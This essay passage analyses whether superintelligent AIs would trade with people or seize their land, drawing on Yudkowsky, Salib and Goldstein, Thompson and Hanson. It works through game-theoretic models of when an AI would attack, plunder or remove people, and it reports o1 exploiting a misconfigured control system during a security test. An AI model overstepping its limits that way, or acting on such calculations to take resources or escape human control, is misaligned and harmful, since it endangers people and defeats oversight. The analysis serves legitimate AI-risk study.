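Taking people's land is likely to pay better than trading with them because growing food is an inefficient way to use sunlight. Suppose one person's food takes 2,000 square metres of farmland, and solar panels on that land would supply an average of 10 watts per square metre. The panels would deliver 20,000 watts, while a human body runs on about 100. For trade to pay better, the person's work would have to be worth more than what machines could do with 200 times the power. The cost of building panels and computers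 would reduce the advantage of taking the land. An AI would also probably cover deserts before farmland, so the incentive to take farmland would grow as unused land ran out.

People who own the farmland could live on rent instead of working, but an AI strong enough to seize the land would not need to pay for it.

### A tiny cost still needs a reason

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky wrote his MIRI essay in September 2024 to refute this. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the light it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion, which he compares to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune.

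Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would lose very little by leaving the gap. But Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. His wealth alone gives him no reason to; he would have to want something that the $77 would achieve. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted nothing from Earth would get slightly less of what it did want if it left the gap.

If the AI did want to keep people alive, it would need very little of the Solar System's energy to do so. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

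An AI that already controlled the rest of the Sun's output would give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the total by leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI still confined to Earth would give up a much larger share of what it could reach by leaving people their farms, mines and power stations. One reader of the essay added that delay matters too, because with more energy early on, an AI could send out more probes and reach distant stars before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

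The argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this partly because if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks that an AI with many goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance with a little more energy. Even a lazy AI might build tireless machines to do its work.

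His example of a driven AI is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, the program o1 had to break into had failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a badly configured control system and used it to launch a new copy of the program that displayed the text o1 was looking for. This is good evidence that training on hard problems makes AI persistent at a task, but weaker evidence that an AI would keep gathering resources after finishing one.

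A reader replied by citing HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its developers trained it to win, and once a win is secure it often takes more moves than it needs. When they tried to penalise long games, the program either did not change or played worse. So a very capable system need not press every advantage. But HexHex can fully achieve its goal, while an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible could always make more. Every powerful AI would also have to show restraint, since a single one without it could take the sunlight.

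### Would slight concern be enough?

Yudkowsky's argument applies to an AI that doesn't care about people. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might care at least a little, and several readers thought Yudkowsky should have answered him. By the essay's own figures, an AI that devoted one billionth of its resources to people could cover Earth's sunlight twice over. Readers also pointed out that Arnault gives to charity, about $100 million by one estimate. Yudkowsky replied that he never meant to deny this. Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, so his gifts don't show that he would pay for any particular thing a stranger wanted.

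Sceptics doubt that an AI's slight concern would go to people in particular, since the AI could care slightly about countless other things. One answer is that people already exist, so an AI has to decide what happens to them, which is not true of most things it might spend resources on.

The concern would also have to be of the right kind. An AI with a faint liking for human thought might prefer filling its computers with imitations of small parts of a brain to keeping people alive. The concern would also have to be strong enough that the AI would spend what saving people required at the time. If the AI would pay a dollar to keep someone alive, and the cheapest way cost two, that person would die. Slight concern is therefore more likely to save people once an AI has vast resources than while Earth is most of what it has.

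If an AI's slight concern for people did save them, they would survive because of the AI's goals, and trade would have little to do with it. Their position would resemble that of horses kept for pleasure.

Other readers suggested selfish reasons for sparing people. A superintelligence might one day meet others from elsewhere in the universe and want to show that it could be trusted. Or it might suspect that it was living in a simulation built to test how it treated its makers. If it would lose everything by failing the test, sparing Earth would be worthwhile once it put the chance of such a test above 4.5 in ten billion. But the AI could also imagine testers who rewarded the opposite behaviour. And another superintelligence might learn little about how the AI would treat an equal from its kindness to people who cannot strike back.

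### Replacing people with better partners

Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that an AI that valued trade might still replace people with a better partner. That partner would probably be another AI. J. Storrs Hall argued that an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to spend its resources improving itself alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that a community of AGIs trading with one another could improve rapidly and leave people behind. Comparative advantage would still give AIs a reason to trade, but they would not need people for it.

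To replace people, an AI would need the power to remove them, and it would have to gain more than it lost. The losses include any fighting, the damage from it, the risk of defeat, and the resources needed to build the replacement. Suppose the cook's resources could run one more AI. The replacement would make 10,000 designs a day, while buying the cook's ten meals gains the AI at most 95, so replacing the cook would leave it at least 9,905 designs a day better off. If replacing the cook lost the AI the equivalent of a million designs, it would make up the loss in about 101 days and keep the gain from then on. Patience can make cooperation more attractive when partners deal with each other repeatedly, but it also makes it easier to justify a single large loss for a permanent gain.

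While AIs depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, removing those people would ruin the AIs too. This dependence protects people until machines can do all of that work.

Matthew Barnett thinks wages may well fall below subsistence, but he expects that even misaligned AIs could find it best to trade peacefully. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that people would fight back, that other AIs might come to distrust one that killed its trading partners, and that an AI could easily get the raw materials in human bodies from other sources. He added that even small drawbacks to killing people would be enough, as long as they outweighed the benefit. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, for example, but it would gain too little to make a war worthwhile.

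Barnett's critics replied that a superintelligence could design a virus or microscopic machines that killed everyone before anyone could resist, so it would lose almost nothing by attacking. He considered this speculative. He has a good point that an easy victory can still be unprofitable. But he mainly counts the atoms in human bodies as the benefit, while Yudkowsky counts all the land and sunlight that people use, which would be a much larger gain.

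### What force cannot take from ants

Power does not always make taking better than trading, because some things, such as work, are hard to take. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) uses the example of ants cleaning pipes. People could kill a colony and seize its dirt and crumbs, but to get their pipes cleaned they would need the ants to cooperate, and they have no way to tell ants what to do.

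Grace bases her estimate that ants could clean a small cafeteria on how fast meat ants strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to remove 1.5 kg of meat, it carries about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. Farmers have used ants to control pests since about AD 400, so people already value ants' work when it requires no instructions.

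Ants also pass the resource test, because they need little food and people can't build machines that small to do the same jobs. People would do much worse on this test if a superintelligence could build robots that did human work with fewer resources. Grace concedes that AI will probably learn to do everything people do, but she sees no reason for it to become very powerful at the same moment. Between those two points, people might have many niche uses, and AI could tell them what it wanted.

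A commenter in the same debate proposed that people give mosquitoes stored animal blood in exchange for not biting. He thought this would be cheaper than exterminating them, and that only the lack of communication prevents it. Another commenter replied that people may soon be able to wipe mosquitoes out and might do so even if they could bargain. The first answered that better technology would also make blood cheaper, so people would not necessarily choose extermination. But people would have to pay for blood every year and for extermination only once. Even if both became cheaper at the same rate, people who looked far enough ahead could still prefer extermination.

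### Trade and seizure in North America

Writers who doubt that AI would trade with people often cite the European conquest of North America. Europeans took most of the land, but they also traded with Native Americans on a large scale, especially for furs and deerskins. That trade depended on Native hunters, but settlers who wanted to farm the land had much less use for them. As Yudkowsky notes, Native Americans' labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. When the United States took that land, it also replaced the trading partners it lost, since the new farmers sold crops to the cities and bought manufactured goods.

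*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) tries to explain when settlers and Native Americans bargained over land and when they fought. Fighting is costly, so both sides usually do better by agreeing on a price. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the choice in their model depends on the relative costs of fighting and bargaining. Better weapons make fighting cheaper and therefore more likely, while clear land rights make bargaining easier.

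The cost of taking something by force also limits what a buyer will pay for it, much as the cost of an AI limits a human wage. Suppose some land is worth $1,000 to settlers, and taking it would cost them $800 in lives, supplies and the risk of defeat. They will pay up to $800 to avoid a war. If the cost of taking it falls to $100, they will pay at most $100. The owners may value the land at $500, but if they can't win a war, they can only choose between $100 and nothing. Trade can therefore continue even when it does the weaker side little good.

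War with Native nations was expensive for the early United States. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war to secure land for a few intruders would cost other Americans a thousand times the land's value in taxes. Treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, according to *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of Anderson and McChesney's article. The journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, writes that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and in 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations. By the twentieth century, the government had paid about $800 million for their land, according to *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an article very hostile to the federal government.

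As the government grew stronger, the terms became worse for Native Americans. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's account of the Great Plains describes the period after 1812 as a buyer's market, in which poverty and pressure from settlers usually left Native Americans no option but to sell. Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid. Spirling (2014) studied the wording of these agreements and reports in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* that they became harsher over the nineteenth century.

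Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame for the later wars on the standing army. Settlers who had to fight for land themselves had good reason to negotiate. Once federal soldiers did the fighting, taxpayers paid much of the cost, and officers could advance their careers through war. An AI with robots that could seize land easily might likewise have less reason to bargain.

The standing army can explain only part of the shift away from peaceful bargaining. Tierney dates the army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and The American Conservative dates it to the end of the Civil War in 1865, but the shift began before both. Settlers also wanted more land as their population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870.

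Counting treaties against battles can also make the earlier period look more peaceful than it was. The Cherokee were settled farmers, and the United States had recognised their rights to their land in Georgia by treaty. After prospectors found gold there, Georgia tried to take over the territory. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, acting without the nation's authority, signed a treaty giving up the land, and soldiers later forced the Cherokee to move west. The 1835 agreement counts as a treaty, though most of the Cherokee had never agreed to it. Clear land rights may have made it easier to bargain with the Cherokee, but they did not stop a stronger party from taking their land.

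Even a completed sale could leave the sellers with little. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that in 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre. The government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. It also failed to pay the Santee what it had promised. After a crop failure in 1862, the Santee tried to take their land back by force. The army defeated them in about a month, and the government hanged 38 of them.

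## Whether contracts and repeated dealing would restrain a stronger AI

The United States signed an agreement with the Santee Sioux and then did not pay them what it had promised. Two recent defences of trade with AI address when a stronger party would keep its word. Salib and Goldstein rely on courts and the value of future trade. Thompson asks what would still restrain an AI too strong for any court to control.

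### A war that leaves both sides worse off

Under today's law AIs are property. Salib and Goldstein model where that could lead once AIs are moderately powerful, meaning they could win or lose a war against people. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. People attack by switching an AI off, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attacks by stopping people from pursuing their own goals. Both aim for a permanent victory, because a partly defeated opponent could strike back.

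| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking either way, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

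Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose people still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting back, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement exists, because there is only 3,999 to share, and the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. People also give something up by respecting the right, so the AI may doubt that they will keep doing so.

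Humans and AI could sign a peace treaty, but no court could enforce it. If either side broke the treaty and won, there would be no judges left, or nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore hope to rely on ordinary contracts that a court can enforce, such as an exchange of computing power for a vaccine.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which depend on one another. A right to make contracts is of little use to an AI that cannot keep what it earns, so it also needs property rights. It needs to be able to sue anyone who damages it or its property because otherwise people could force it into agreements by threatening such damage.

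### How 1,667 contracts could outweigh a war

In their model, each side gains 3 from every contract that both honour. A side that breaks its promise has to pay damages and legal costs, which leaves it with 2, so both sides perform. Attacking can gain a side 5,000, but it can win a war only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 contracts, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

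This sum treats an attack as if it wiped out everything the attacker had already earned. In the smaller example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, a successful attack is worth 10 and each honoured contract is worth 4, so three contracts are worth 12. A player who attacks in the third round is counted as getting 10 in total, despite having already earned 8 from the first two contracts. A real AI would keep those 8 and finish with 18. Since it keeps its past earnings even if it attacks, only the prospect of future trade can restrain it.

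A known last round would therefore ruin the arrangement. The AI would attack in that round, because attacking would give it 5,000 instead of 3. People would foresee this and attack one round earlier, the AI would foresee that, and so on back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires a game with no fixed end. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked whether both sides might already foresee an end, since AIs will probably keep improving faster than people. Salib agreed that a predictable end in the near future would probably mean war now, and said it has to be unclear to both sides that trade will run out.

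Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, and write that including it would in general just mean that more contracts were needed. That is true only of a very patient AI. Let the discount factor *d* be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Trade that goes on forever is then worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, it takes 3,583 contracts to pass 5,000. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of contracts is enough.

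How much patience that requires depends on the length of a round. With one contract a day, the AI must value a payoff a year away at least about 80 percent as much as the same payoff today, which does not take unusual patience. With one contract a year, it must be extremely patient, discounting the future by less than 0.06 percent a year. The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that trade ends for some other reason, so even an AI that cared equally about all times would attack if it put that chance above 0.06 percent per round.

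The payoffs matter just as much. With the appendix's figures of 10 for a victory and 4 for each round of trade, endless trade is worth more than victory whenever *d* is above 0.6. Salib and Goldstein say that their numbers are only illustrative, and they are right that many small gains can exceed one large one. But whether the small gains would add up to more in practice depends on how much an AI would gain from each deal and from a victory, and the model provides no evidence about either.

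### Fear of being attacked first

Even when trade is worth more than war, an AI that expects people to attack does better to attack too. If future trade is worth 5,001, the AI does better to attack when it thinks there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that people are about to attack. If future trade is worth 10,000, it can put that chance as high as 83 percent and still prefer to trade.

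Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger than those from war, so trade could still be the better choice for both sides despite considerable mistrust. They also think legal rights would reduce the mistrust by showing AIs what people intend, so they would grant the rights early, while people can still make AIs work without pay. People would be giving up an advantage, which AIs could take as a sign of good faith.

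*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines a similar game, in which people decide whether to trust an AGI or act against it first. If the AGI would gain by seizing control, people who know this will not trust it, and no peaceful outcome is stable. Rights can therefore help restrain an AI that would attack only to protect itself, but they do much less to restrain one that would attack even if it were safe.

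### Whether trade has kept the peace among people

Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on human conflict. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those people became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace.

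The experiment is the best evidence that trade itself makes a difference, because participants were chosen at random, but it measured votes, not violence. Cause and effect are harder to separate in studies that compare countries or cities, because peace also makes trade easier. In all of this research, both sides were human. Neither could copy itself, and neither had machines that could do everything the other did.

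One of Salib and Goldstein's historical examples shows how valuable trade can fail to protect the traders. The Inquisition in Portugal seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, whose property might be seized before they had paid their debts. This hurt the country, but the Inquisition used what it seized to find more victims, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it. Salib and Goldstein use the case to explain why AIs would need the right to sue. The example applies equally to people who depend on trade with a group of AIs, if one of those AIs can keep what it steals while the others bear most of the loss.

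In the interview, Salib gave a more hopeful example, similar to Barnett's about Costa Rica. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, partly because it expects the trade to continue. However, Guatemalans grow the coffee, and the United States has no machines that would grow it better on the same land.

### If people have nothing left to sell

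Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails if people have nothing to offer. An AI would then do best to seize people's resources at once, and its legal rights would give it no reason to hold back. People could sell the land, metal and computers they own, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. When a reader asked whether AGIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein answered that this depends largely on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something.

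Salib and Goldstein give several reasons to think that people might keep an advantage over AI at some jobs. Human hands may remain better than robots at some delicate work, and developers may lack the data to train AI for other tasks. Current AIs fail unexpectedly at tasks that look easy, so people could stay ahead at an odd assortment of jobs. AIs trained on human writing might also come to prefer that people do certain things, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. They expect all such advantages to run out at some point.

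After that they rely on comparative advantage. In one of their examples, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use all its computing power on primes.

Salib and Goldstein ask what would limit the number of copies an AI could make of itself. If the limit is energy, keeping people alive uses up what the AI is short of, and they expect such an AI to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If the limit is computer chips, people have a better chance, since they can live without advanced chips. Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the limit.

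This distinction could protect people for a while, but probably not permanently. An AI that was short of chips today could get more later by turning the resources people live on into chip factories.

Filan also raised the problems of wages too low to live on and jobs that take longer to explain than to do. Salib accepted that either could happen and thought it important to find out which conditions lead to which outcome.

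### If trade makes the AI stronger

An AI that earns money can spend it on weapons, political influence or research into making itself more capable. Filan imagined a deal in which people give an AI computer chips in return for later medical treatment, and the AI uses the time before the treatment is due to get better at war.

Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights could backfire. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully, grow rich and become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people. People would then face a war they could not win, when they might have won an earlier one. Salib and Goldstein still think that rights reduce the danger overall, because they expect the earlier war to happen anyway if AIs have no rights. That argument depends on their first table being right. If people could keep AIs under control without a war, granting rights would be an avoidable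 risk.

They would also attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to disclose how they used their computing power, and the law would forbid them to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would have no general right to copy themselves or keep secrets. Because an AI with property has something to lose, courts could fine it for small offences and switch it off only for the worst. Salib compares such an AI to Jeff Bezos, who obeys many tiresome laws because access to markets is worth more to him than anything he could steal.

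People could also give AIs more to lose from war. Salib and Goldstein suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. In their example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect to get 40 percent of the original resources by fighting, so it would accept any peaceful settlement that gave it more. If the AIs instead had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 2 percent, they could expect about 93 percent from fighting. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most about 7 percent.

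### Who would grant the rights

AI companies would have little reason to build an AI they could not own or direct. Salib told Filan that if a law simply freed every AI above some level of ability, companies might stop building such AIs or move abroad. An AI could instead owe its makers perhaps 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times their money. Filan pointed out that this would work like a tax on trade between AIs and people, which could prevent some deals, though only until the debt was paid.

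US states, however, have enacted or proposed laws that deny AIs legal personhood, according to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026). The paper recommends basic rights for AIs that count as persons, along with a compulsory off switch and a fair hearing before anyone uses it. A hearing might reassure an AI that people would not switch it off merely to replace it with a more profitable one, which is the fear that drives Salib and Goldstein's first game. But the switch would not protect people from an AI that could disable it.

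### Punishment and escape

In each of Thompson's four models, people have less power than in the one before. In the first, which he illustrates with an AI that needs zinc, people can still punish theft. The threat works only if punishing the AI costs them less than tolerating the theft. Suppose punishment costs $2 million. People would punish the theft of $10 million worth of zinc, and the AI knows this, so it buys the zinc instead. If it steals only $1 million worth, they are better off doing nothing. Thompson compares this to the crime that every society tolerates because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by stealing small amounts often.

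This is the only one of the four models that does not require people to produce anything. They could own the zinc and never work, and the AI would still have to pay for it, provided they were strong enough to punish the AI for not paying.

In the second model, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs rule the neighbouring areas, and people can move. Thompson gives the ruling AI three options in each period.

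- It can plunder, which pays *S* once. Many people then leave, and it gets only *s* in each later period.
- It can skim, taking little enough that people stay. This pays *T* in every period.
- It can buy what it wants, which pays *E*.

He assumes that *S* is the largest of these, followed by *T*, *s* and *E*. Skimming therefore gets the AI more than buying would, so it never buys anything. People in this model survive without anyone trading with them.

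Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *d*), and plundering is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging shows that the AI skims if

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the discounted loss from people leaving, and the right side is the extra gain from taking everything now. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI skims when *d* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

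If human labour is worthless, being able to leave one AI for another gives people little protection. A rival AI gains from taking them in only if they produce more than they use up. If they don't, the rival has no reason to admit them, and the AI they are fleeing loses nothing when they go.

### A ruler that taxes

The third model has a single AI that nobody can punish or escape. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output. A passing bandit takes everything, but a ruler who expects to stay leaves people enough that they have a reason to keep producing.

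The payoffs are the same as before, except that *T* is now a tax, and income falls to *s* after plunder because people who have lost everything produce little. The AI taxes people rather than plundering them under the same condition as before, *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because software has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He warns against trying to make AI safer by having it care only about the near term, since an impatient AI is more likely to plunder. A patient one might commit to a fixed tax rate if people would then produce enough extra to make the commitment worthwhile.

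This is a low standard of good treatment. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, where the AI owns everything people make and pays them nothing. It would feed, educate and heal its slaves as far as this raised their output. By the same logic, it would have no reason to look after anyone whose care cost more than their work was worth.

### When patience stops protecting people

In Thompson's model, the monopolist can buy, tax or plunder, but it cannot remove people and use their land, energy and materials itself. That is the main danger when an AI could do more with those resources than people can. The following calculation, which is not Thompson's, adds this option to his model.

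Suppose that removing people costs the AI *K* now, including any fighting and damage, and brings in *R* in every later period from the resources they used. Removing them is then worth −*K* + *dR*/(1 − *d*), while taxing them is still worth *T*/(1 − *d*). The AI prefers taxing if

*T* + (1 − *d*)*K* ≥ *dR*.

As *d* approaches 1, the term with *K* disappears, and the condition becomes roughly *T* ≥ *R*. A very patient AI gives little weight to a one-time loss, so it compares what people yield each period with what their resources would yield without them.

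With the earlier figures, and with *K* at 1,000 and *R* at 50, the options are worth the following amounts to the AI.

| Discount factor | Plunder | Tax | Remove people | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −950 | Plunder |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | −550 | Tax |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | 3,950 | Tax |
| 0.995 | 2,090 | 8,000 | 8,950 | Remove people |

An AI with some patience would not plunder people, but a more patient one would remove them. In this example, the AI switches to removal at a discount factor of about 0.9905, even though removing people costs 25 times what they pay in tax each period. A higher cost would move that threshold closer to 1 but not eliminate it. If *R* were 30 instead of 50, removal would not pay however patient the AI was.

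Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI. If the AI can remove people, this holds only while they are worth at least as much to it as the resources they use. If their labour is worthless, *T* is close to zero. The AI then spares them only if its one-time loss from removing them exceeds everything it would gain afterwards, which is less likely the more patient it is.

In a footnote, Thompson cites comparative advantage as a reason for *T* to be above zero. But comparative advantage can make people useful to an AI without making them more useful than the land and energy they use.

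The same problem affects Salib and Goldstein's game, where the winner of a war collects 5,000 once. Farms, mines and power stations go on producing after someone has seized them. If they brought the AI 4 in every round, a sufficiently patient AI would choose war over trade that brought it 3, however large its losses in the war.

The result would change if an AI that killed its trading partners lost *c* in every later period because other AIs refused to deal with it. A patient AI would then spare people as long as *T* + *c* was at least *R*. *Against Coercion* (2026) offers a reason to expect such a loss. It proposes that AIs should own the computing power they need and their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and argues that they would value this legal order partly as protection against one another. To avoid losing that protection, an AI might respect people's rights too,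 which is close to Robin Hanson's hope for a law that both people and AIs want to keep. However, AIs could also agree to protect one another and leave people out.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last model, an AI with no lasting control over people gets a single chance to take what they have. This might happen if many AIs competed for the same territory and none expected to hold it for long. Thompson adapts the model from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

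People move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI steals it all, so they produce only what they need for themselves and offer to make more, which the AI cannot steal because it does not exist yet, if the AI pays first. The AI can take the little that people have, ignore them and get *I* by doing something else, or pay now and receive zinc worth *E* later. It pays in advance when β*E* ≥ *I*, or β ≥ *I*/*E*, where β is its discount factor over the wait. For example, if the zinc is worth 50 and the alternative is worth 40, the AI pays if β is at least 0.8.

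This bargaining power is real, and people have it because work is harder to seize than goods. But the model leaves out some of what a much stronger AI could do. After people delivered the zinc, the AI could take back its payment, unless they had already used it up, as they would with food or medical treatment. It could also force people to work, which Thompson considers only when discussing his monopolist.

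If human labour is worthless, the offer has no value. Once an AI can get zinc more cheaply with its own machines, *E* falls below *I*, and β would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. In Thompson's model, the AI then ignores people, who live on what they make for themselves. He assumes they have too little to be worth robbing. That may be true of their zinc, but even a poor farmer occupies land, and the AI will take it if doing so is worth more than anything else it could do with the same effort.

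### Paying an AI that wants nothing from people

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to limit the damage, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to arrange such a deal. This follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument that the victims and the source of a harm can both gain from a deal if bargaining is easy enough.

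People who suffer greater harm may be willing to pay more to stop it, but they don't have more to pay with. Suppose that cleaning up its pollution would take a thousandth of the AI's computing power. People would have to offer something it valued more than that. Money would work only if it could buy something the AI wanted, and a self-sufficient AI has no use for people's goods or work. If it did want their land or computers, it would buy them only if taking them would use up more of its resources. People would therefore need to be able to defend their property or have someone else willing to defend it.

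## Living on property when wages are gone

People whose work is worth nothing could still live on rents, dividends and savings, as in Robin Hanson's proposal, provided that AIs respected people's property.

In 2009 Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree looks for friends, low prices and safety from thieves, whereas someone moving abroad to work cares whether employers there want their skills. The retiree has little reason to ask whether the locals share their values, and Hanson thought people should judge future robots as a retiree would. If the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people's "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

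J. Storrs Hall's rules of property and reciprocity support a similar conclusion, though people without useful work would have only their property to offer in return. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, James Miller supports Hanson's idea by pointing to today's pensioners, who no longer produce anything. Younger people could band together and take their savings, but they don't. But Miller also warns in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that a superintelligence might use up the planet's resources out of indifference to people.

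### Why AIs might keep the law

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson replies to readers who thought robots would exterminate people and explains why he expects robots to respect property. Many groups could rob or kill a minority if they could organise it. Short people, for example, could kill all the tall people tonight, but then blond people might be next, and nobody could be sure where it would stop. Organising a seizure takes resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first seizure also makes the next one easier to organise, which gives everyone else a reason to oppose it. And if the victims live and work among everyone else, they hear of the plan early and have friends and business partners who would be harmed by it.

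Fear that their own property would be seized next could strongly deter AIs from seizing people's property. Suppose people own 1 percent of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seized that 1 percent and divided it in proportion to what each already owned, each would become about 1 percent richer. An AI that wanted as much wealth as possible would oppose the seizure if it added more than about one percentage point to the AI's own risk of losing everything. If people owned only a ten-thousandth of all wealth, an added risk of one in ten thousand would be enough.

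But people own nearly everything at the start. If they own 90 percent, a successful seizure makes each AI ten times richer, and only a risk above 90 percent would deter it. In those early years, people would need some other protection, such as the power to punish theft.

The deterrent also works only if AIs believe that a seizure would spread. The line between people and AIs is fairly sharp, unlike the line between tall and short people, so AIs could agree to take from people alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that AGIs of similar design might coordinate better than people do, which would make such an agreement easier to reach and to trust.

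Hanson's forecast depends on robots becoming powerful gradually, obeying the law at every stage and staying well integrated into society. He observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Part of his argument comes from his 1994 essay about uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload would remember a human childhood and might have human relatives, whereas an AI built from scratch would have neither and might deal mostly with other AIs.

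Katja Grace replied to Hanson that shared values would in principle be far better than law, since an AI that wanted people to get what they want would do more for them than a trading partner. She still expected law to matter more in practice. Nobody can predict exactly what a much more intelligent agent will do, so it is hard to tell whether it has the values its makers intended. It is easier to check whether it follows a simple rule, which is how people already control companies. An inspector can find out whether a firm gives its staff toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everybody's values. And even if an AI's makers knew its values were good, everyone else would have to trust them.

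Grace makes an exception for an AI that gains control of everything almost at once, in which case its values matter most. Her argument is a good reason to prefer rules while people can enforce them, as when a court can fine a company after an inspector's visit. It doesn't explain why AIs would keep obeying the rules once people can't enforce them.

### What protects retirees today

Pensioners have protections besides property law. Workers expect to grow old themselves, most old people have younger relatives, and old people vote. Many pensioners also live largely on state pensions, which depend on voters' willingness to keep funding them.

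AIs may become obsolete, even though they will not age into humans. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have a reason to want a law that protected the weak from the strong. This is probably the most promising part of the comparison. The argument would fail if AIs could keep upgrading themselves, or if they settled on a law that protected obsolete AIs but not people.

The protection that family ties give people carries over less well to AI. Nazi Germany murdered people with mental illnesses and disabilities, and protests by relatives and clergy helped bring about an official halt in 1941, although the killing continued in secret. Even these victims had relatives in the society that was killing them, and few AIs would have any comparable tie to people.

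In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson recommends strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. If such contracts became deeply rooted in the law, later generations might hesitate to break them for fear of undermining the other contracts they relied on.

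Votes protect people only while people make up most of the electorate. One of Hanson's readers imagined 100 trillion AIs sharing a democracy with 10 billion humans. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so the AIs vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They give everyone already alive a lifetime supply, but anyone born later has to buy oxygen at the market price. No AI would have to break the law for this to happen, or for a burst of inflation to wipe out people's savings, which the reader also thought possible.

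### Taking property by law

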